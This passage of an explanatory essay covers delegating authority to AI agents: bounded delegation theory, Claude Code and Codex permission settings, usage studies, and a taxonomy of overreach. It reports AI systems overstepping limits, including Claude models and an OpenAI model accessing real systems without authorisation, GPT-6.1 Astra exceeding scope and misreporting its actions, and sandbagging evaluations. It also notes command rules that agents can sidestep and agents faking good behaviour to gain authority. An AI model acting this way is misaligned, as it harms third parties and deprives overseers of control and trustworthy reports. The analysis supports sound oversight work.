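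The designer can reduce the danger by limiting the share of patients the AI can influence, but this also reduces the possible benefit. If 25 percent of patients need treatment and the attribute singles out only 1 percent of all patients, the AI can cause at most that 1 percent to be mistreated. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the best and worst cases change in a fixed ratio. A designer who gives each case a fixed weight then does best with either full trust or none, unless the two are equally good. When the split is closer to even, an intermediate arrangement can be best.

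A bound therefore beats both extremes only for some kinds of misalignment. It does so in the bolt example because the agent's bias is moderate, so the limit mainly removes orders that the company wouldn't want. A hostile AI can misuse any option it has. Limiting its influence still limits the damage, but granting it partial authority isn't automatically better than refusing to delegate.

### When limits leak

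The theory also assumes that the agent can't choose anything outside the delegation set. The less the agent's preferences match the company's, the more the case for delegating depends on enforcing that limit. With a bias of 0.2, enforcement matters little, because even if the agent always ignores the limit, the company's loss is 0.040, less than with a fixed order. With a bias of 0.4, delegation is worthwhile only because of the limit. If the agent ignores it on more than about one occasion in ten, chosen at random, the company would do better to fix the order at 500 bolts.

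People can also give an agent false information to get around a limit. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves that when a user has a single best action, no guardrail can change what the agent does for an honest user, keep honesty the user's best policy, and leave the best action available through some other report. Suppose the agent refuses orders above 800 bolts unless a manager marks them as urgent. A manager who needs 900 for routine work will mark the order as urgent. The company can remove the exception and deny her the bolts, or keep it and accept that some orders will be falsely marked as urgent.

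### When good behaviour is a way to win authority

A company that gives an agent more authority after a good trial assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the trial. Suppose an agent with a bias of 0.4 orders exactly the right number for six months. The company concludes that the agent has no bias and removes the limit. The agent then orders what it prefers, and the expected loss rises to 0.160, nearly twice what it would be if the company never delegated.

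Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change once agents act for many different people and for other agents. Even without a plan, an agent may behave differently wherever it detects a test if its training rewarded it for doing well in tests.

An agent may also gain by deliberately doing badly on an evaluation, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* defines capability as the highest action an agent can take, and the principal caps the agent's actions according to its evaluation score. If more capable agents are also more biased, the principal does no better with the evaluation than with a single cap for all agents. For example, a strong agent with a bias of 0.3 should have a cap of 0.7 and a weaker one with a bias of 0.1 a cap of 0.9, but the strong agent could fail the evaluation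 on purpose to get the higher cap. If bias falls as capability rises, the principal can give higher caps for higher scores, and agents gain nothing by sandbagging.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, propose that a principal who can't restrict an AI's options or punish it can instead test it with simulated tasks that it can't distinguish from real ones. A misaligned AI that acts on its preferences will eventually do so in a test and be found out. If it behaves well to avoid detection, it also behaves well in real tasks. With enough tests, the principal can do as well as if the AI were aligned. The method depends on convincing simulations, which are easier to build for bolt orders than for a merger. It also requires that the AI can't recall how many tasks it has done.

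If the company never relaxes a limit in response to good behaviour, an agent gains nothing by faking it. The limit also restricts the harm a hostile agent can do, although that harm can still be considerable. Suppose the company allows any order between 200 and 800 bolts, and the agent always picks the permitted number furthest from the number needed. The expected loss is 0.32, almost four times the loss from ordering 500 bolts every month.

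## Limits set by the operator

A limit of 800 bolts on an agent's orders takes effect only when the operator enters it in the agent's settings or in the ordering software. A constraint set this way is a *configuration limit*. The software's developer also builds in limits, and suppliers and banks impose their own. Someone who says that an agent "can spend 5,000 dollars" may mean any of these limits, or may only be describing what it spent last month.

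### Ability, ceiling, setting and use

Suppose the company bought its purchasing agent from a software developer. The agent has the *ability* to place orders of up to 50,000 dollars alone, because the company's credit would cover them if no rule stopped the agent. The developer's *ceiling* for these orders is 10,000 dollars, the highest limit that the settings page accepts. The company's *setting* is 5,000 dollars. In *use*, the largest order the agent placed alone last month was for 3,000 dollars.

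Each figure can change while the other three stay the same:

| Event | Ability | Ceiling | Setting | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Suppliers extend more credit | 80,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| The developer releases a new version | 50,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| The company changes the setting | 50,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
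| The company needs a more expensive part | 50,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

If every limit holds, then

use ≤ min(ability, ceiling, setting)

Only the lowest of the three limits matters at any time. If suppliers cut the company's credit to 2,000 dollars, the agent can't use all of the 5,000 dollars that its setting permits. If the agent places a 9,000-dollar order on its own, the inequality is false, so the company knows its setting has failed, even though the grant hasn't changed.

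The operator's setting and the agent's use of it are the easiest to confuse. An auditor who reads a year of orders and finds none above 3,000 dollars knows how the agent has used its authority, but the operator's limit may still allow an order for 5,000 dollars.

### Codex: what it can touch and when it must ask

Coding agents have the most detailed settings of any widely used AI agents. Slides from UT Austin reduce the settings of two of them, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to what the agent can access or change and when it must ask for permission.

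Codex has a separate control for each question, as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains. The *sandbox mode* determines which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the network. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system restricts a program. The *approval policy* determines when Codex must stop and ask. The two combine as follows:

| | Asks on request | Never asks |
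| --- | --- | --- |
| Read-only sandbox | Reads files; asks before edits, commands or network use | Reads files and does nothing else |
| Workspace sandbox | Edits files and runs commands in the project folder; asks before going further | Does the same in the project folder and can't go further |

In both rows, "never asks" leaves Codex with fewer options than a policy that asks, because nobody can approve an exception. With no sandbox, the same policy lets Codex do anything the user's account can do. An operator can therefore learn little about an agent's autonomy from its approval policy without also knowing the sandbox mode.

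These products change quickly. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has retired an approval policy named "untrusted", which some teams relied on for a human check inside the sandbox. A team that wants Codex to ask before every "git push" (the command that sends code changes to a shared copy) now has to write a rule for that command.

Most users choose a ready-made combination. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions") describes three: one that asks the user, one that sends the same requests to an automatic reviewer, and one with full access. An organisation can disable any it doesn't want its staff to use.

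### Claude Code: six modes

Claude Code combines the two questions in its *permission modes*, which Anthropic documents in detail. Most of them correspond to one of the forms of authority that a company could give its purchasing agent:

| Mode | What Claude Code does | Form of authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Reads, then proposes changes | Advise |
| Manual | Asks before most edits, commands and network use | Act after approval |
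| Accept edits | Edits files in the project folder; asks about most other things | Act and report, for edits only |
| Auto | Sends most other actions to a second model, which blocks risky ones | Act after approval by software |
| Don't ask | Runs what the user approved in advance and denies the rest | Act alone, within a fixed list |
| Bypass permissions | Runs almost everything at once | Act alone |

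No mode makes Claude Code announce an action and wait for a veto. The user can interrupt Claude Code at any time, but a fast command may finish before she has read it.

Manual mode was the default when Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new ones. In August 2026 the company began making auto mode the default, and current versions start in it in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Sessions with no person present start in Manual mode unless configured otherwise. Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval, so a requirement to ask has the same effect as a prohibition.

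### What the settings restrict

The individual settings of both products divide into constraints and settings that determine who decides:

| Subject | Claude Code | Codex | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | A rule can remove a tool altogether | An administrator can list the permitted connections to outside tools | Constraint |
| Data | A setting can block reads outside the project folder | An administrator can forbid reading named files | Constraint |
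| Network | Sandboxed commands have no access by default | Commands have no access by default; the operator can allow or deny sites by name | Constraint |
| Named commands | A rule can force a prompt | A rule can force a prompt | Authority over a class of decision |
| Reviewer | The user or a second model | The user or a second model | Who holds the right to approve |

Codex can also search the web without giving its commands network access. By default, it reads stored copies of pages from an index OpenAI maintains. This reduces the chance that Codex reads instructions an attacker has recently added to a page, though OpenAI advises users to distrust the stored copies too.

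A rule for "git push" defines a class of decision by the name of a command. The *classifier*, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, sorts them by consequence. By default it blocks releases to customers, mass deletion of stored data and grants of access to other people. Its decision also depends on who created what the action would affect. For example, Claude may delete jobs that it started in the same session, but the classifier blocks it from deleting a database that already existed, unless the user named that database. A purchasing company could likewise let its agent cancel orders that the agent placed, but not a colleague's.

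Limits on money and time need a different mechanism. Permission rules of this kind examine each call separately, so they can't add up the cost of several calls. Claude Code lets an operator attach a custom program that inspects each action before it runs. This program could keep a running total of spending or refuse orders after six o'clock. For a purchasing agent, a spending limit set at the bank would be simpler and would also cover any other agent using the same account.

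### When an approval ends

A user who approves an action may also be approving later ones without realising it. When she selects "don't ask again" for a shell command in Claude Code, the software saves a rule that applies to every later session in that project. The similar choice for a file edit lasts only until the session ends, according to Anthropic. In auto mode, telling Claude that it may carry out a blocked action normally permits it only once.

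When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, passwords and keys are available only during project setup. The system removes them before the agent starts work, so the agent can't misuse them, whatever it has been told.

Revoking a permission takes effect only when the change reaches the running program. Claude Code applies a new rule to the agent's next action, even in the middle of a task. Codex reads some policy changes only at its next launch, so OpenAI's *Managed configuration* tells administrators to have users restart it. Until the restart, a running agent continues under the old policy.

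### Who may set what

The developer, the operator and the user can each set limits, but some are reserved for the developer. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and only Anthropic can change those thresholds. A few actions also trigger a prompt or are refused in every mode, although a user in bypass mode can turn off the prompt for dangerous deletions.

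OpenAI gives the operator two kinds of settings for Codex. *Requirements* are constraints that users can't override. *Managed defaults* are starting values that users can change during a session, and Codex restores them at the next launch. If the company's 5,000-dollar limit were a managed default, an employee could raise it to 9,000 dollars until the next launch. To prevent this, the company would have to make the limit a requirement.

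OpenAI is also an operator, since its staff use Codex. By its own account, it doesn't let them run the agent outside the sandbox, and its network policy requires approval for unfamiliar sites. These limits are stricter than those the product sets for customers.

When rules conflict, Claude Code and Codex generally favour the stricter one. Claude Code checks prohibitions first, then rules that force a prompt, then permissions, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad prohibition. In Codex, an administrator's command rules can forbid an action or force a prompt but can't permit anything. Both approaches are simpler than that of KAoS, which compares priorities and dates.

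Codex departs from this principle when a user belongs to several groups. It applies only the first matching group's requirements. If the engineering group has a rule about sandboxes and the finance group has one about approvals, an employee in both would be subject only to the rule of whichever group came first.

An operator can also lose a limit by mixing old and new settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system of permission profiles, which was still in testing in July 2026. If an older sandbox setting remained in any configuration file that Codex loaded, Codex normally used that setting and ignored the new profile.

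### A developer's rules for the reviewing model

Anthropic's published rules for its classifier divide authority over a single action quite finely. By default, the classifier blocks a "force push", which can erase other people's work from a shared copy of the code. Writing "you can force-push" isn't enough to permit it. The user has to name the branch (the line of work that the command would overwrite), because the danger depends on which branch it is. An administrator can list storage and services that the organisation trusts, and the classifier then allows Claude to send data there, but the listing doesn't permit Claude to delete anything in them.

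In auto mode, some actions remain blocked whatever the user writes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the example of sending secrets outside the organisation. An operator can block other actions in the same way. The block restricts only what the classifier may approve, so a user can still leave auto mode and approve the action by hand, or run the command herself. To bind the user as well, the operator has to add a prohibition that applies in every mode.

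The agent is a fourth party that might change the settings. In the ordinary sandbox, Codex can't write to the folder that holds its project configuration. Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own window, since it could use them to change its permissions. Another rule blocks it from starting a new agent that would run without approvals or a sandbox. A purchasing agent needs the same protection, because it could raise its 5,000-dollar limit if it could edit the file that contains it.

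There are also limits on what a project's own files can set. Claude Code ignores a project file that sets sessions to start in auto mode or bypass mode. This is sensible because people often download projects from strangers, who shouldn't be able to decide how much authority an agent has on someone else's computer.

### Enforced limits and stated limits

The company can write "never order from unapproved suppliers" in the agent's instructions, or it can make the ordering software reject such orders. The instruction influences what the model tries to do, but the software can block a forbidden order even if the model attempts it. Claude Code's permission rules are the second kind of limit. Anthropic describes them as "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model".

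Between a plain instruction and a physical barrier there are several intermediate kinds of limit, which fail in different ways:

| Limit | What upholds it | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to the agent | The agent's compliance | The agent misreads or disregards it |
| Boundary stated in conversation, in auto mode | A classifier that rereads the conversation | The message drops out of a long conversation |
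| Rule against a command | Software that compares text | The agent writes the command another way |
| Sandbox | The operating system | Someone disables it or opens it too widely |
| Check at the destination | The bank, supplier or code host | It covers only that destination |

If a user tells Claude "don't push" in auto mode, the classifier will block pushes even though its ordinary rules allow them. It finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each check. When a conversation gets too long, the software condenses it, and the instruction may be lost. Anthropic recommends that anyone who needs a "hard guarantee" prohibit the action in the settings.

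A rule against "git push" blocks commands that begin with those words, but it doesn't block "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program. An agent may bypass it by accident, just by writing the longer form of the command. The University of Vermont also warns its staff that Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in tools or through shell commands, and that a control on one route doesn't automatically cover the other.

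If a sandbox blocks network access through the operating system, every command that needs the network fails, however it is phrased. But a sandbox can distinguish only things like files and addresses. It can keep a purchasing agent off a supplier's website, but it can't detect an order that would embarrass the company. The instruction "ask if a purchase might look improper" covers cases that nobody could write as a rule, though it isn't guaranteed to work. An operator needs both sandboxes and instructions, and should rely on instructions alone only where it could tolerate a failure.

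An operator's limits also depend on what the software does when enforcement fails. Claude Code denies an action if Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but returns no verdict. According to OpenAI's documentation of June 2026, Codex did the opposite with requirements that an administrator kept on OpenAI's servers. If it had no valid stored copy and couldn't fetch a new one, it ran without them. A company that wanted these limits to hold during a network failure had to install them on each computer.

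### Separating human involvement from reach

Two proposals from 2026 describe an agent's configuration in more general terms. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta use *autonomy* for how much an agent does without human involvement and *agency* for what it can perceive and affect. Their five levels of autonomy are adapted from the user roles of Feng and colleagues, running from operator to observer. The five levels of agency are new:

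| Agency | What the agent can reach | For the purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only the material it receives | Compares offers that a manager pastes in |
| 2 | Safe local tools | Checks the totals with a calculator |
| 3 | Outside sources, to read | Searches marketplaces |
| 4 | Outside records, with changes that are cheap to undo | Prepares a draft order |
| 5 | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo | Places the order |

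The two dimensions match Codex's two controls fairly closely, with the sandbox limiting agency and the approval policy limiting autonomy.

Safin and Balta argue that reach and autonomy are separate dimensions but that a designer has to choose them together. An agent should have less reach when nobody reviews its steps, because its mistakes then go uncorrected. They recommend two combinations for regulated work. A "supertool" has great reach but acts only on command, like an agent that updates an official record when a civil servant tells it to. An "autonomous monitor" runs unattended but can only read, like one that scans new laws and posts summaries. An agent with both great reach and great autonomy offers the most value, but they consider it the hardest to deploy.

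An operator can move an agent along either dimension. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, while escalation stops it only when the agent judges that it should stop. Checkpoints are easier to audit because everyone knows where they are. Having the agent save orders as drafts lowers its agency from level 5 to level 4, which may justify removing an earlier checkpoint.

The trade-off between the dimensions is a reasoned proposal, unsupported by measurements. Safin and Balta draw curves of equally viable configurations but state that they assume no formal relationship. The trade-off is weaker when errors are easy to detect without a person. An agent that places orders alone may be safer than its position on the chart suggests if a system automatically checks every delivery against its invoice.

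### Authority that depends on current evidence

A setting stays in force until somebody changes it, even if the reasons for it have disappeared. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that recalculates an agent's authority as conditions change. The principal declares a ceiling, and the agent's *effective authority* at any time t must stay within it:

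A_eff(t) ⪯ A_ceiling

The symbol ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". Autonomy is one of those respects, and the system records it separately from permissions, spending limits and approvals. An agent can therefore keep its access to a market but lose the right to trade there on its own. Shajari also separates capability from authority, so an agent that learns a new skill does not gain permission to use it.

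Within the operator's limits, evidence determines how much authority the agent may use. Suppose tests showed that a trading agent works well in calm markets. If prices begin to swing widely, those results are still valid for calm markets but no longer apply to current conditions. Although the agent itself hasn't changed, the system then reduces its authority, perhaps to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations. The system can restore that authority if the market calms down.

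The system can also stop actions that are already under way. Each change in effective authority raises a counter. Suppose the agent gets permission for a trade when the counter is at 41. If the agent's limit falls while the trade is queued, the counter moves to 42, and the last checkpoint before the broker rejects the trade because its permission has the old number. An ordinary setting might stop new requests but let the queued trade through.

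Shajari tested this mechanism with prepared scenarios and a simulated broker, and claims only that it works in one field. The protection works only if someone has declared which evidence supports which permission. If nobody had recorded that the tests assumed calm markets, the price swings would not change any permissions.

### A credential for trades up to 50,000 dollars

A broker cannot check a limit that exists only as a setting in another company's software. A *verifiable credential*, a signed digital statement that others can check, lets an agent carry proof of its authority. Suppose an investment firm issues its agent a credential for trades of up to 50,000 dollars each until March 31. The agent presents it with every order, and the broker checks the firm's signature, the amount, the date and a public register of revoked credentials. The broker would reject an order for 60,000 dollars,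 or an order of any size placed after March 31.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) makes such delegation one of four layers of an agent's identity. The others cover the agent's underlying model, its behaviour and its cryptographic keys. The delegation layer ties the agent's actions to a human principal for a limited time, so that the principal can't later deny responsibility. The behaviour layer is meant to detect when somebody replaces the model with a malicious one and keeps using the old credential.

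Unlike revocation, expiry ends an agent's authority even if the firm forgets about the agent. Revocation is faster, but only if the broker checks an up-to-date register. The credential in the example also doesn't limit the total traded, so ten trades of 40,000 dollars would all pass, just as ten small orders for valves avoided the purchasing company's approval rule. Ramil and colleagues list overspending a budget among the threats they consider, and to prevent it, someone would have to track the total across every broker.

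A valid credential shows that the firm authorised trades of this kind, but not that any particular trade is wise. It restrains the agent only where the other party insists on seeing it.

### How people use the settings

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how much autonomy its customers' agents exercised. It used Claude Code sessions, which it can follow from beginning to end, and 998,481 randomly chosen actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It could examine those actions only one at a time.

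Experienced users approved actions automatically more often than new users, but they also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping) compared with about 5 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. Users were supplying missing information or corrections in 32 percent of interruptions, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

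Claude also limited itself by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns had nearly doubled in length by early January, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects that an influx of new users and the return to office work after the holidays contributed to the decline. Exercised autonomy can therefore fall across a product even when its settings and competence stay the same.

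Of the actions taken by customers' own agents, 80 percent appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67 percent) than for simple ones (87 percent). This may conflict with Safin and Balta's advice if complex tasks also need more reach, but the study didn't measure whether they do.

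Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar actions for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Automatic cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering. Customers might also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

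Many people configured Claude Code loosely, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users had written a rule to permit some shell commands, and many of these rules covered a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files and send data, so permitting Python amounts to permitting almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules this broad.

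Users who did see prompts approved 97 percent of them, although they rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposed. To test how carefully people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that it was a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. After 50 or more prompts in a session, testers rejected about 5 percent.

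Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working on their own projects. These limitations are unlikely to explain a difference of 75 percentage points. A weaker comparison in the same article found more unintended harm in manually approved sessions than in auto mode, but it covered only sessions that a safety system had already flagged, and users had chosen their own modes. The experiment is the better reason to doubt that an "act after approval" setting gives a person control. The classifier still let through about one dangerous command in nine.

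### Does a new setting change the system's autonomy?

Suppose the company raises its purchasing agent's limit from 5,000 to 8,000 dollars. The program is the same and chooses no better than before. The new limit is itself a change in autonomy on the grant reading, but on the capability reading it only gives the agent more opportunity to use the autonomy it already had.

The word "opportunity" fits some settings better than others. When an operator switches off Codex's network access, Codex has fewer options but the same authority over the decisions that remain. Raising the purchasing limit is hard to describe as a change in opportunity, because the agent could already propose an order for 7,000 dollars. The change moves the decision on such an order from a person to a program, even if months pass before one comes up.

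Some settings also change how the agent behaves. Claude Code's auto mode encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, which are one of the main reasons it stops. A user who chooses the mode to avoid prompts therefore also gets an agent that is less inclined to escalate and more inclined to use the authority it has, though it may be no more competent.

Changing the reviewer is the hardest case. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that when a second agent takes over approvals, the main agent keeps the same sandbox, approval policy and network limits. The main agent alone has gained nothing, because it still has to ask. But the two agents together now make decisions that the main agent used to share with a person. Whether autonomy has increased depends on whether "the system" means the main agent or the pair. If the purchasing company replaced its manager with a program that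 approved orders above 5,000 dollars, the agent's written grant could stay the same, but no person would decide on any order.

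## When a system acts outside its authority

The purchasing agent can accept any of 120 offers, but the company lets it accept only 60 of them on its own. An agent *overreaches* when it takes an action that is possible but not permitted. The purchasing agent would overreach if it accepted one of the 40 offers from unapproved suppliers, or one of the 20 expensive offers without the manager's required approval.

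Under this definition, overreach does not depend on the outcome. If the agent accepts a forbidden offer and saves the company 2,000 dollars, it has still overreached. People who delegate seem to agree. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, cite research in which users often regretted delegating when an agent overstepped its authorisation, even if they rated the result as successful.

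### Why an agent oversteps a limit

| Cause | Example | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stated the limit | The company never mentions unapproved suppliers | State it |
| Someone stated the limit but nobody enforced it | The ordering software transmits forbidden orders | Block them in the software |
| The agent misread the limit | It applies the 5,000-dollar limit to each item, not each order | Reword the limit and test it |
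| The agent understood the limit and disregarded it | It knows the supplier is unapproved but buys because stock is low | Retrain or replace the agent, or narrow its authority |

These causes can overlap. Weak enforcement explains how the agent could place a forbidden order, but not why it tried to, so an investigator has to look at the agent's behaviour as well as the barriers.

It is hard to tell whether a system misread the limits of its authority or disregarded them, because it takes the same action in both cases. The best evidence is usually the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, though that record may be incomplete.

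An agent can also lose track of a limit. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI changed a model's training after finding that the model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs. Repeating the limit during the task might be enough to correct such an agent, even though it looks disobedient.

### Needless escalation

The opposite fault is to escalate a decision that the agent had the authority to settle. Not every such escalation is a mistake, because the agent may have good reason to doubt a particular order. Let q be the chance that the order is bad, d the chance that the manager catches a bad order, L the loss from a bad order and c the cost of asking her. Asking is worthwhile if

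q · d · L > c

Suppose 3 percent of routine reorders are bad, the manager catches 90 percent of the bad ones, each bad reorder costs $40, and each request takes $2 worth of her time. Asking then saves $1.08 on average but costs $2, so an agent that asks about 100 reorders wastes $92 on average. It should ask only when the chance of a bad reorder is above about 5.6 percent. If a bad reorder cost $400, asking would save $10.80 on average, and the company probably should not have delegated the decision.

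The formula leaves out the cost of offers that expire while the agent waits, and of approval fatigue.

### What users report

Mittal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on eight Reddit forums about AI agents. They looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent doesn't carry out a task the way the user expects. They excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

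They first read posts by hand to draw up categories, then had a language model search for more and sort the whole collection. It found failures in 4,367 posts, with 6,623 instances in total. These fall into 23 categories in seven groups:

| Group | Share of instances | Most common category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
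| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundary | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Expressing too much certainty (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | (a single category) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | (a single category) |

The autonomy boundary group contains both overreach and needless escalation:

| Category | Instances | Share |
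| --- | --- | --- |
| Working outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Taking a consequential action without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Bypassing a security control | 88 | 1.3% |
| Asking when it should have proceeded | 81 | 1.2% |
| Acting outside its role, such as editing when asked to advise | 52 | 0.8% |
| Creating unnecessary sub-agents or giving them too much power | 42 | 0.6% |

In this group, overreach outnumbers needless escalation by 956 instances to 81, or nearly 12 to 1. The real ratio is probably lower, since people are more likely to post about a deleted folder than about an unnecessary question.

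On the other hand, 956 is too low a count of overreach, because some of the adherence failures also broke limits. Agents ignored explicit instructions in 863 instances and departed from the expected course of work, such as an agreed plan, in another 763. Counting all of these as overreach would raise overreach from 14 to 39 percent of the failures. The true share is somewhere in between, since an ignored instruction could be anything from a ban on touching a file to a preference about style.

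The categories describe what an agent did, but rarely why. Because the study's standard is what users expected, it also includes cases where an agent crossed a limit that the user never stated.

Two of the researchers checked the sorting on 95 posts. About 95 percent of the labels it had assigned were right, but it had missed about a third of the labels it should have assigned.

The shares of Reddit instances don't show how often each failure happens to users. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users each read scenarios for five categories and reported whether anything similar had happened to them. Their answers barely correlated with the Reddit shares. Bypassing a security control accounts for 1.3 percent of the Reddit instances, but 5 of the 17 people asked about it said it had happened to them.

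The respondents gave that failure an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, the highest of all, compared with 1.93 for needless escalation. They also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. They rated bypassing controls, acting without asking and giving sub-agents too much power as both serious and hard to notice, so users may miss much of the overreach. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the averages are rough.

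New instructions were the most common long-term remedy among respondents who had experienced a failure, making up 36 percent of the remedies they described. For autonomy failures, respondents tended to change the agent's permissions. A new instruction makes sense if nobody had stated the limit, but it does little if the agent interpreted the limit correctly and exceeded it anyway.

Narrowing an agent's authority doesn't eliminate any kind of failure. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds and found every kind at both low and high autonomy, although the failures took different forms at each.

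### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing firm, the test machines did have internet access.

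The models had authority to attack the simulated systems but not real ones. Nobody had told them about this limit because nobody involved thought they could reach a real system. The unstated limit was the original cause, and the false statement about internet access made the problem worse. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope.

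The models differed in how they reacted to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It continued the attack every time.
- **Claude Mythos 5** reasoned that one step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The step affected 15 real systems.
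- **An internal research model** concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after breaking in.

Mythos 5 seems to have understood the limit but misjudged whether it applied. Opus 4.7 came closer to disregarding the limit, at least in the two runs where it didn't persuade itself that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits how the runs began better than how Opus 4.7 ended them, and Anthropic has a stake in how the incidents are classified. It was discussing an outside review with METR. Anthropic noted that its newest model behaved best, but warned against drawing conclusions from three incidents that weren't a controlled comparison.

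### Non-public files on an Australian portal

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had difficulty getting the figures, it took unauthorised actions and opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

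Two parties had set limits. OpenAI said its models "are supposed to" answer such questions from published statistics, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length. That expectation restrains a model only if training or instructions convey it. The other limit came from the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that blocks were "telling the AI agent, 'no'", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. If he is right, the limit was clear enough for a person to understand, and the model disregarded it. But the model may have misread the refusals as technical obstacles.

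OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that they had done so "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report. The later wording is a weaker admission, because any agent with discretion does many things that nobody directed, such as choosing which website to read first, and most of them are within its authority.

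OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian health department, OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the information its agents should have been able to reach, because that depends on the policies of the agency that holds it. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried to bypass access controls and failed. They could not open the files behind those controls, but they still exceeded their authority if the attempts themselves were forbidden.

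OpenAI took about two months to discover the access to the portal, and Albanese wanted to know why the government's systems had failed to detect it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed the activity on their systems either. These cases support the survey respondents' expectation that serious overreach is hard to notice.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

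In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also didn't always accurately report what it had done.

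This case is harder to classify by cause because it concerns a tendency across tests rather than a single event. A model that fails to check back may have misinterpreted the limits of its task, or it may have understood them and continued anyway. If it also misreports its actions, an investigator can't determine which happened by asking it. OpenAI planned to look for the cause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

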